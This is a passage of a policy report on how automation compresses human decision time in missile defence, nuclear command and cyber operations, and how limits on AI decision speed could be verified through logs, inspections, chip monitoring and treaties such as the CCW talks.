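Space-based interceptors would leave even less time for a human decision. These are small armed satellites meant to ram a long-range missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. At that stage the missile is easy to see by its flame and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But the boost phase of a typical solid-fuel missile lasts only about 170 seconds, according to *The "Golden Dome"* by the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026). Even an automatic system probably could not fire for the first 45 seconds, and it would usually need at least 30 more seconds to establish that the rocket was a missile on an attack path.

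#### What a minute of human judgement costs

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many interceptors a defence would need. The answer depends heavily on the release time, which runs from the missile's launch until the interceptor fires and includes any human decision. In simplified form, for missiles fired from one small area:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

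interceptors needed = missiles × 4 × (Earth's radius ÷ reach)² × sin(highest latitude covered)

Satellites circle the whole Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far away to intercept a given missile. If a longer decision halves the distance an interceptor can cover, the defence needs four times as many satellites. The table applies the formulas to four missiles launched from North Korea and interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second. It allows 65 seconds for detecting and tracking a liquid-fuel missile and 45 seconds for a solid-fuel one, the times that Stein and colleagues cite from a 2003 study.

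| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors with no human decision | With 30 seconds to decide | With 60 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, an existing liquid-fuel missile | 289 seconds | 550 | 730 | 1,030 |
| Ordinary solid-fuel missile | 190 seconds | 1,300 | 2,100 | 3,800 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 9,100 | 44,000 | Impossible |

A human decision is therefore possible against some of today's missiles, but taking a minute to decide nearly doubles the number of interceptors needed against the Hwasong-15 and almost triples it against an ordinary solid-fuel missile. The real numbers of interceptors would be higher than the table's, because the model assumes that they reach full speed instantly and never miss. The opponent can also remove that minute by building missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with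 a 100-second burn would be only about 5 per cent heavier.

Removing the human decision is the easiest way to save money on satellite-based missile defense. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that stopping ten missiles would take 7,800 satellites and cost $720 billion over two decades. Stein and colleagues infer that this estimate assumes a release time of about 15 seconds, which would leave "functionally no decision time". Lamb allows 30 seconds for assessment and estimates that stopping ten missiles would take 40,000 interceptors.

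An automatic defence could attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket like the Norwegian one that alarmed Russia in 1995. An opponent might also launch cheap rockets to make it use up its interceptors. People could still set conditions in advance, such as activating the system only in a crisis and only for launches from North Korea. An Aegis crew controls its ship's most automatic mode this way. But an officer who sets conditions months before a launch knows nothing about that launch. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, has argued that the system must make decisions without human input, according to Jason Sherman's (2025) *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*.

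#### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, does not yet have space-based interceptors. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages. The first, due by 2028, combines existing systems to protect against small attacks by countries such as North Korea and against surprise attacks on US leaders. The second, due by 2035, relies on new technology. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of interceptor components by August 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

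Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, told Congress in April that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase interceptors unless they proved "affordable and scalable". Funding is also uncertain. In November, Senate appropriators criticised the Pentagon for relying on one-time funding and asked for an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

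A restriction could ban countries from testing or deploying interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile during boost. The ABM Treaty set a precedent by prohibiting all space-based missile defences. As with multiple warheads in 1969, a ban would be easiest to agree before flight tests give one country a lead. It would also need to cover suborbital tests, which a participant at an industry event suggested as a cheaper way to test the part that hits the missile (Defense One, 2025).

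The United States would lose its earliest chance to stop an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives leaders time and options in a crisis, which is plausible for a small attack. A president who expects the defence to stop one missile has less reason to retaliate before it lands. But interceptors that hit warheads later, as the warheads coast through space, could provide much of the same benefit and leave minutes to decide instead of seconds. The Space Force asked industry for proposals for such interceptors in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Their main weakness is that they must distinguish warheads from decoys.

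Russia and China would probably welcome a ban, but the Trump administration would probably refuse it. Yet the interceptors could leave American leaders less time to decide, too. Stein and colleagues expect opponents to respond with fast-burning missiles, anti-satellite weapons and flatter trajectories. A submarine-launched missile on a flatter trajectory arrives sooner, so a programme meant partly to protect leaders from surprise attack might give them less warning.

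### AI in nuclear warning and command

In nuclear command, AI can increase or reduce decision time, depending on the task. A government that banned it altogether would remove the gains along with the dangers.

| Use of AI | How it could give leaders time | How it could take time away |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising launches in sensor data | Identifies an attack or dismisses a false alarm sooner | Officers spend extra minutes checking a result they cannot explain |
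| Detecting preparations for an attack | Could add hours or days of warning | May persuade a leader to strike first on weak evidence |
| Proposing responses | Shortens the briefing | Steers a hurried leader towards the top suggestion |
| Ordering a launch | Doesn't give any | Removes the human decision |
| Finding an opponent's mobile missiles | Doesn't give any to the opponent | Makes the opponent afraid to wait |

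Amoroso and colleagues warn that checking an AI system's output may take as much time as the system saves. Officers need to check it partly because AI can make strange mistakes that a person would never make, and partly because it often cannot show them how it reached its conclusion.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce almost entirely false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and glints of sunlight, and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. Suppose also that it never misses a real attack and that the chance of one is one in 1,000 a year. The system will then raise about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every thousand years, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 0.1 per cent. Officers would have to check every alarm, however good the system's record.

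But officers already check their warnings, and Amoroso and colleagues' argument counts against AI only if its output takes longer to check than what it replaces:

time gained = assessment time saved − extra checking time

If software identifies a launch three minutes sooner but officers need five extra minutes to understand why it flagged the launch, the president loses two minutes. Software that displayed the satellite and radar data side by side might need no extra checking. In 1979, officers took up to six minutes to dismiss a false attack warning by comparing the display with the sensor data. A tool that made that comparison instantly could have saved most of that time without assessing whether an attack was under way.

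Detecting preparations for an attack is riskier. In his 2020 article, Klare points out that nobody has data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, because none has ever happened. A model trained on war games would learn what the games' designers expected. The Soviet Union tried a similar search with human agents in 1981, when Andropov made it the KGB's main task. An automated search could examine far more data but would also have no past attack to compare it with. The extra days of warning would be harmful if a leader used them to strike first.

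Automated advice could also lead to what Klare calls a "flash war", by analogy with sudden stock-market crashes. One country's software detects signs of an attack and recommends raising the alert level. If the country does so, the other country's software treats this as further evidence of an attack and recommends raising its own alert level, and so on. A person who had to approve each change could break this cycle, but only if they had information that did not come from the software.

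These differences suggest a rule that would let software detect launches, compare sensors and carry messages, but not order a launch, raise the alert level or recommend a nuclear strike. Governments would lose little by forbidding automatic launch orders, and Amoroso and colleagues think the major nuclear powers already agree that people must make the decision. Russia might still object to wording that covered Perimeter. A ban on recommendations would meet more resistance, because militaries want help planning under pressure. Limits on software that hunts for missiles would be harder still, because it also finds conventional targets.

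A ban on all AI in nuclear warning would hurt some countries more than others. Those with few satellites and poor radars are the most likely to misread an alarm and might gain the most from better analysis of the data they have, so they would have good reason to refuse.

### Cyber operations by AI agents

In cyber operations, AI takes time away mainly from network defenders. When a company announces a software flaw and releases a patch, attackers try to exploit the flaw before defenders install the patch.

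The Zero Day Clock, an industry project, tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. According to The Cipher Brief, this average fell below a year in about 2021, a month in 2025, and both a week and a day in 2026. The project expects it to fall below an hour later in 2026 and below a minute by 2028. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploits, and the forecasts extend a trend that may not continue, but the fall so far already matters. If a hospital needs seven days to test and install a fix and attackers take 30 days to exploit the flaw, its staff can spend three weeks on other things first. If attackers take one day, the hospital is exposed for six days even if its staff start immediately.

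Attacks also depend less on skilled people. An essay in The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's description of Mythos as an AI model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them with little or no human help. The essay also cites Sean Heelan, who argues that a capable state's output of such attacks now depends on how much AI processing it uses rather than how many skilled hackers it can recruit. Defenders can use the same abilities. In late 2024, Google's AI system Big Sleep reportedly found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before any human defender. None of these examples measures how fast an AI attacker would beat an alert defender.

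#### Which cyber decisions need a person?

The Cipher Brief essay argues that waiting for a human reviewer can let an attacker act before the defender does, so it favours letting software install some fixes on its own. It distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones. Under the delegation rule, the argument is sound for routine fixes. A faulty fix may stop a computer from working until staff remove it, but leaving a serious flaw open may do far more harm. A hospital would still want a person to approve changes to equipment that keeps patients alive.

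Retaliation is different because an attacker can disguise where an operation comes from, and a counter-attack may damage an innocent country's systems or start a wider conflict. Working out who was responsible can take days, but a government can usually wait because hitting back does not repair the damage. The greatest danger, as Klare notes, is an attack that cuts nuclear commanders off from their sensors during a crisis. Better protection for the networks that connect them would help more than a faster response.

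#### Buying time by restricting access

Restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would hurt defenders too. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude had found over 500 serious flaws in popular open-source programs, including many that experts had missed for decades. Developers can fix such flaws before attackers find them. A more selective restriction would give defenders access first and delay everyone else.

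An AI company could do the same with a single discovery. If its model found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and government secrets, the company could tell the government and keep the details from everyone else. It could also stop its models from helping outsiders look for the weakness. This would give organisations some time to switch to stronger encryption.

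The value of secrecy depends on who finishes first. Suppose defenders need D months to replace the weak cryptography, and that an outsider would take M months on average to find the weakness independently. If the outsider's chance of finding it is the same every month, then:

chance that defenders finish first = exp(−D/M)

With illustrative values of three months for the replacement and twelve for the outsider, defenders finish first 78 per cent of the time. If the replacement takes two years, the figure falls to 14 per cent. A second outsider working at the same rate would halve M and reduce that 14 per cent to about 2 per cent. Secrecy therefore works best for flaws that defenders can fix quickly. Cryptography is a hard case because banks, governments and manufacturers may need years to replace it.

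The strongest objection is that others will find the same things. A company can restrict its own models, but not those of rivals or other countries. Even announcing that a weakness exists may speed up rivals' search by telling them there is something to find. Secrecy also hurts defenders, who have to spend money on a replacement without seeing the evidence for it.

This objection limits how long a restriction can work, but even six months might be enough to protect the most important systems. A restriction is harder to justify if there is no plan for using that time. A government could go further and ask its own companies to pause such research. But laboratories in other countries would have little reason to join, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it for its own use.

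### How separable is the harmful speed?

Harmful speed is easiest to separate from other useful capabilities in the case of boost-phase interceptors, because it comes from a distinct piece of equipment with a single job. A government that gave up these interceptors could keep its warning satellites, radars and other missile defences. It would mainly lose the chance to destroy missiles before they release decoys.

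In nuclear command, governments could allow AI software to compare sensor data but forbid it to order a launch, because these are different tasks even if one program can perform both. Recommendations are harder to classify, since a display that highlights one response may influence a frightened leader as much as an explicit recommendation would.

Targeting software ranks third, because operators can use the time saved by its few clicks for careful review or for another 32 targets. A rule can separate these uses only by governing workload and standards of review, which depend on commanders rather than the software.

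Offensive and defensive uses are hardest to separate in cyber capabilities. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in the same way, and differ in what they do after finding them. A restriction can give defenders a head start, but it cannot slow the tool for attackers alone.

Political agreement would probably follow a different order. Governments are most likely to accept a ban on automatic nuclear launch orders, which few of them want. The United States is spending billions of dollars on boost-phase interceptors, and high costs or failed flight tests in 2027 may do more to stop the interceptors than a treaty proposal would.

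## Could limits on AI decision speed be verified?

A government that accepts a limit on AI decision speed will want to know whether its rivals are keeping it. Verification, the process by which parties check each other's compliance, has to show that a country is observing the limit and reveal cheating before the cheater benefits. It must also avoid exposing secrets that would help an attacker. Governments have often made arms control agreements without verification. Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026) and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

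### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute much of this record to a conflict between two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building more weapons, than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there will be no agreement.

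Their model shows how the first requirement depends on the speed of cheating. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, a country has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the country for complying, G is what it would gain by regaining the weapon, and k is what it spends on an attempt. With illustrative values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, a 22 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating that has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 25 per cent, the chance of detection has to be 87 per cent.

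Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They could not do the same for military aircraft, since civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared inspectors would also discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

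Inspecting command software to verify a delay could expose military secrets, because the code that enforces the delay may sit in the same system as the target lists, the intelligence sources and the rules for choosing weapons. Inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq after 1991. The office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes thoroughly without learning how to get at him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

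Clever design can sometimes ease the trade-off. At the Soviet missile factory that American inspectors monitored under the INF Treaty, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Verifying a speed limit would require a comparable device that measures only the delay.

### Detection, response and breakout

Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for their government to do something about it. An agreement passes this test if:

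detection time + response time < breakout time

Time is measured from when a country begins to cheat. Response time is how long the other side needs to cancel the advantage, for example by restoring its own weapons. The figures below are illustrative, although the breakout time for the warheads is consistent with Karas's estimate that reloading a large number of them would take weeks to months.

| Limit | Detection time | Response time | Breakout time | Result |
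|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads removed from 100 missiles | 2 days | 30 days | 60 days | Passes with 28 days to spare |
| A dismantled class of missile | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | Passes with 1 year to spare |
| A 60-second software delay, inspected twice a year | Up to 6 months | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Fails |

The warhead limit passes only because the example involves 100 missiles. A crew might put the warheads back on one missile within a day, but one missile would change little. Even with 28 spare days, a re-alerting race would be possible, because the side that started first would be ahead for a while.

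Even under constant monitoring, a side that switched off its software delay would gain a very short lead. If inspectors noticed the change instantly, the other side would still need five minutes to switch off its own delay, the same time the cheater took. That lead might not matter in a long campaign, but it could decide a battle between two swarms.

### Why software is hard to check

A minimum decision window could be a single number in a settings file, such as the 60 seconds a console waits before letting an operator approve a strike. Changing the number to zero removes the window. An army could also keep two versions of the program and show inspectors the slow one.

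For autonomous weapons, another obstacle is that armed forces would regard a software inspection as far too intrusive, according to Altmann (2024) in *Verification Is Possible*. Freezing the software after an inspection would prevent later changes, but it would also stop armed forces from fixing faults and adapting to an enemy.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which would be difficult to hide. Looking for tests is much less useful for detecting the removal of a delay, because engineers have already tested the software that makes the recommendation and have little else to test once the pause is gone. Operators may still need to practice at the faster pace, however, and other countries could look for signs of that practice.

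### Watching exercises and counting strikes

European countries already observe one another's military exercises under the Vienna Document, a confidence-building agreement. Altmann suggests similar observation visits to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. In his view, warning signs would be reactions too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

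Observers at military exercises could also check whether crews obey a minimum delay between the software's recommending a target and the crew's firing. A crew that fires after 20 seconds has broken a 60-second rule, but one that waits 70 seconds every time may be doing so only because observers are present. Observing exercises is an established practice, but timing decisions would require access to the consoles, which armies would be reluctant to give.

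In a war, other countries could estimate how quickly an army reviews targets from the number of its strikes. Suppose an army declares that it has 40 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and satellite images show that it hit 1,000 targets in a day. Even with only one reviewer for each target, the average review could have lasted no more than about 19 minutes. That would be evidence against a claim that every target received half an hour of review, unless the army had reviewed many of them before the war. This method works only if the army reports its number of reviewers honestly, and it can't detect a single hurried decision.

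### Logs that nobody can quietly alter

The weapon's own controls would provide a better record. Gubrud and Altmann propose a way to show, after an attack, that a person ordered it.

1. The console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing any part of the record would produce a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
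3. A "glass box", a tamper-proof device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The console sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes. The country keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks and checks that they still produce the same hashes.

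If the weapon fired before the console issued a command, no person at that console ordered the attack. For inspectors to check a minimum decision window, the console would also have to log when the recommendation appeared. An inspector who found a recommendation at 14:02:10 and an approval at 14:02:31 would know that the operator approved it 21 seconds after it appeared.

The organisation could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 5 per cent of a country's attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 60 attacks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. If only one attack in 1,000 broke it, the chance would be about 6 per cent, so inspectors would also need the right to ask about specific attacks that looked suspicious.

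A country could evade the system by using weapons or consoles that it had not declared. It could also exploit a badly written rule by having the software recommend every object as soon as it appeared on the screen, so that the 60 seconds might be over before anyone looked at the target. Inspectors could spot this in the records, but only if the rule defined a recommendation precisely. Even an accurate log cannot show whether the operator used the time to think, because someone who waits a minute and then clicks leaves much the same times as someone who spends the minute checking.

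Military secrecy limits how soon inspectors can see the logs. Altmann rejects live monitoring because it could give an enemy information during the fighting, and he expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. The logs therefore could not stop a breakout, but they could still deter officers who would have to explain their decisions later.

The technology is fairly close to ready. Armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks, software for computing hashes is widely used, and Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. Engineers would still have to build and test the glass boxes, study how the scheme could be cheated, and adapt it for weapons that destroy themselves when they hit.

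In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues agree that logging requires no speculative technology. They worry most that people who read the records would inevitably learn about the country's operations and equipment. Software could check the records without showing them to anyone, but it would be extremely hard to write software that can judge whether an attack was lawful. A limit on decision speed would be easier to check this way, because the program would only have to subtract one time from another.

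### Looking inside the command system

Inspectors could also examine the part of the software that controls the use of force. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes limited-scope inspections to check that any AI in a system cannot control certain functions. To verify a delay, inspectors would examine the connection between the approval button and the weapon. This would expose fewer secrets than a full inspection, but inspectors would also have to be sure that no other connection existed.

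Inspectors would not have to understand the AI itself to verify a limit on its decision speed, because a timer is much simpler to test than a neural network. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Methods for predicting what a neural network will do cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

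It is harder to prove that the inspected software is still in use. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would display a fingerprint of the installed AI model, so that inspectors could compare it with the approved one, perhaps even in the wreckage of a weapon. They know of no such hardware and think developing it might take several years of concentrated work, if it is possible at all. Another idea is to bind a model permanently to one device, which would prevent updates.

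Chips could also enforce a rule themselves. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already have to shut down above certain speeds or heights so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. An army would be far less willing to accept a weapon that might shut down in battle. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a milder version for drones and other military systems, in which the chip only reports whether the system complies. A country could stop the reports and break its promise at any time. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind.

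A separate mechanical or electronic timer, sealed between the console and the weapon, would slow breakout. For an army with 200 consoles and ten repair crews, each needing an hour to remove a timer, restoring full speed everywhere would take 20 hours instead of five minutes. If the seals reported tampering immediately, the limit would pass the breakout test as long as the other side could respond within those 20 hours. But a gap that long would bring back the danger of a re-alerting race. The timers also wouldn't limit hidden consoles that lacked them.

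### What data centres and chips can reveal

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training and running of large models rather than weapons in the field. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, covers rules on large-scale development and deployment. Harack and colleagues, who consider both subjects, judge that countries cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

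Data centres are large, and their specialised chips are easier to track than software. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors can measure enrichment at a uranium plant, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a forbidden computation leaves no comparable physical trace in a data centre.

Researchers are therefore trying to create evidence while the chips are running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a group of machines, so that inspectors can later check what the owner declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws to check its declared workload. Its measurements of an Nvidia H200 include cases in which the chip trained a model while supposedly only running one.

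Inspections are more mature than some technical verification methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that data centres can be physically inspected now, but that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. For checking where exported chips have gone, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes auditor-directed video tours as relatively established but also relatively invasive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access of this kind can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet.

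None of this would do much to verify a 60-second delay. Waiting requires almost no computation, so removing the wait would barely change the current a chip draws. Many targeting programs could also run on a few chips at a base or in a vehicle, which a regime that tracks large clusters would miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that it is fairly easy to scan what users ask a model to do, but very difficult to prove to outsiders that the scan covers everything, even in a monitored data centre.

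Data centres could provide useful evidence when a large model helps to draw up the target list, as Claude did for some users of Maven. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which the operator first uses hashes to commit to a record of everything the model produced, and the inspector then picks a random sample to check. The checks could take place in a neutral data centre that both countries control and that reveals only whether the rules were followed. The record could show when the model made a recommendation but not when an officer approved it, so inspectors would still need the console log.

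Nobody has built a neutral data centre of this kind, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. Experience with nuclear warheads suggests that the five-year estimate may also be too optimistic. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) describes equipment that could confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Researchers have developed such devices, but the devices are still far from ready for use in a treaty.

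### Can physical limits replace software limits?

Since software is so hard to check, governments could limit the equipment it controls. Acton and colleagues would count bombers and missile launchers. SALT II also counted launchers instead of missiles. Satellites are enough to count silos, but launchers on trucks would probably require inspections on the ground.

Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns, and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests limits on visible features such as size, weight, and payload. These might work for large aircraft, but nobody could reliably count small drones that workshops assemble by the thousand from civilian parts.

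#### Distance as a substitute for delay

Keeping weapons far apart guarantees each side some time to react, whatever software the other side uses. If two countries keep their weapons 100 kilometres apart, a drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 33 minutes to cross the gap. A cruise missile at 250 metres a second needs less than seven minutes, and a glider at 3 kilometres a second needs 33 seconds. A buffer zone could therefore prevent surprise attacks by drone swarms, but it would have to be enormous to give much protection against fast missiles.

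Acton and colleagues apply the idea to the high-altitude satellites that carry nuclear warnings and orders. China, Russia and the United States would keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's, apart from brief passes announced in advance. Each country would ideally check the area around its own satellites every two or three hours, so that an attacker could cover only a third to a half of that distance before the next check. At that rate, crossing the full distance would take roughly four to nine hours, so the owner should notice an approach before it is complete. In January 2021, the three countries would have had to move only seven satellites in geostationary orbit to comply.

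#### Interceptors and a perverse incentive

Outside observers can also measure an interceptor's speed. Acton and colleagues suggest inviting Russia to observe American missile-defence tests near Hawaii with the radar on a Russian ship. Interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, the threshold in the 1997 texts, would be exempt. The Obama administration made a similar offer in 2011, apparently for a single test, and Russia dismissed it as propaganda.

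A ban on space-based interceptors would be even easier to verify, because a useful system would require many rocket launches and a long series of tests. Other countries could watch the target missiles and pick up the test signals, which would be evidence of a test even if encrypted.

A cap on the number of interceptors, by contrast, could make human control less likely. In the previous section's simplified model, defending against four Hwasong-15 missiles takes 550 interceptors if the system fires automatically and 730 if a person has 30 seconds to decide. Under a cap of 700, the United States could build this defence only by cutting the decision time below 30 seconds. Unless the cap were too low for even an automatic system to work, it would create an incentive to remove the person from the decision.

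Physical limits therefore work best where the weapon's flight time determines how long people have to decide. Where an army's own commanders set the pace, a cap on bombs or aircraft might reduce the number of strikes, but the army could respond by using fewer reviewers. Cyber operations involve little physical equipment that could be counted, except perhaps the chips.

### Steps that need little verification

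Some measures give people more time even if nobody can inspect the other side's software. Acton and colleagues propose that China, Russia and the United States notify one another of space launches, missile tests and missile-defence tests. Russia already has notification agreements with the other two, but in 2021 China and the United States had none with each other, and no country had promised to announce glider tests. Countries can largely verify a notification by watching whether the launch takes place as announced. Like the notices that SALT II required, these notifications also help officers dismiss an alarm sooner.

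These would be political promises instead of treaties, which may suit governments that distrust each other's treaty record. Acton and colleagues write that the United States worries about Russia's habit of violating agreements, and Russia about the United States' habit of abandoning them. Countries sometimes obey rules without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though armies give up little by obeying either one.

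Wan and colleagues point to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the UN forum where any country could block a treaty. It has 111 signatories, and they argue that it has damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. A similar agreement on decision time might influence many armies without binding the armies with the fastest systems.

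A government can also act alone and invite others to follow. It could require a set review time for buildings and other fixed targets, keep tamper-evident logs for its own investigators, and publish how often its officers met the requirement. Rivals would have no proof that the figures were true, but the reviews would still catch some of the government's own mistakes, even if no one else adopted them. Acting alone would be much harder in ship defence, where a government could lose the ship by waiting an extra minute.

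## Would rules on automation or required delays work better?

To keep people in control of the use of force, a government could forbid its forces to delegate certain decisions to machines, or require them to wait between a machine's recommendation and the attack. It could do either without restricting fast weapons.

### What the Pentagon's rule allows

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before troops receive it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended.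 If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions.

ARI objects that the directive never specifies what counts as judgement, so an operator could comply by glancing at a recommendation and approving it. The directive also applies to weapons, so targeting software such as Maven falls largely outside it. Even the meaning of its central term, "autonomous weapons", is disputed, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes this lack of agreement as a critical gap.

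The directive exempts supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior reviews, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. These exceptions make the directive easier to follow, since no captain has to choose between obeying it and saving the ship. But they also mean the directive does little to restrain automation in the situations where fast weapons create the most pressure to automate.

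A future defence secretary could rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and some legislators want a law instead. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to put such guardrails in the final bill.

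### The promise about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. The governments published it in separate accounts of the meeting, but did not sign a treaty, define any terms or arrange inspections.

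The promise should be fairly durable, because neither government wanted to give the decision to a machine. But the statement gives their leaders no extra time to decide. A president who approved the top item on a software-generated list after two minutes would still have made the decision. The statement also does not cover warning systems or bind Russia, which operates Perimeter.

Broader promises have been harder to obtain. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign principles on human control, clear chains of command and risk assessment for military AI. BTW Media reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments favour responsible use in theory but fear falling behind an opponent that ignores the rules.

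### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have been trying to write international rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report that characterises autonomous weapons and affirms that complying with the law of war requires human judgement and control.

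Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report by having references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. Predictability matters most when time is short, because an operator with a few seconds has to rely on what they already know about the weapon's behavior.

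The next step was to decide what to do with the report. The table draws on Jurist's account of the November conference and on statements at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Who | What they wanted | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a binding protocol | Existing law was not designed for automated targeting |
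| Russia | More discussion by the experts | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of control |
| United States | Several years of detailed work, exchanges of national practice and voluntary norms | The technology and the way states use it are changing quickly |
| India | Time for further deliberation | Rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede research |
| China | A mandate that everyone could accept | Rules should keep developing within the convention |

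The seven countries had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee suggested 30 days over two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

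The proposal was weakened on the last night. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a draft shown on screen at about two in the morning called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. The experts will now work through 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether the result should be legally binding.

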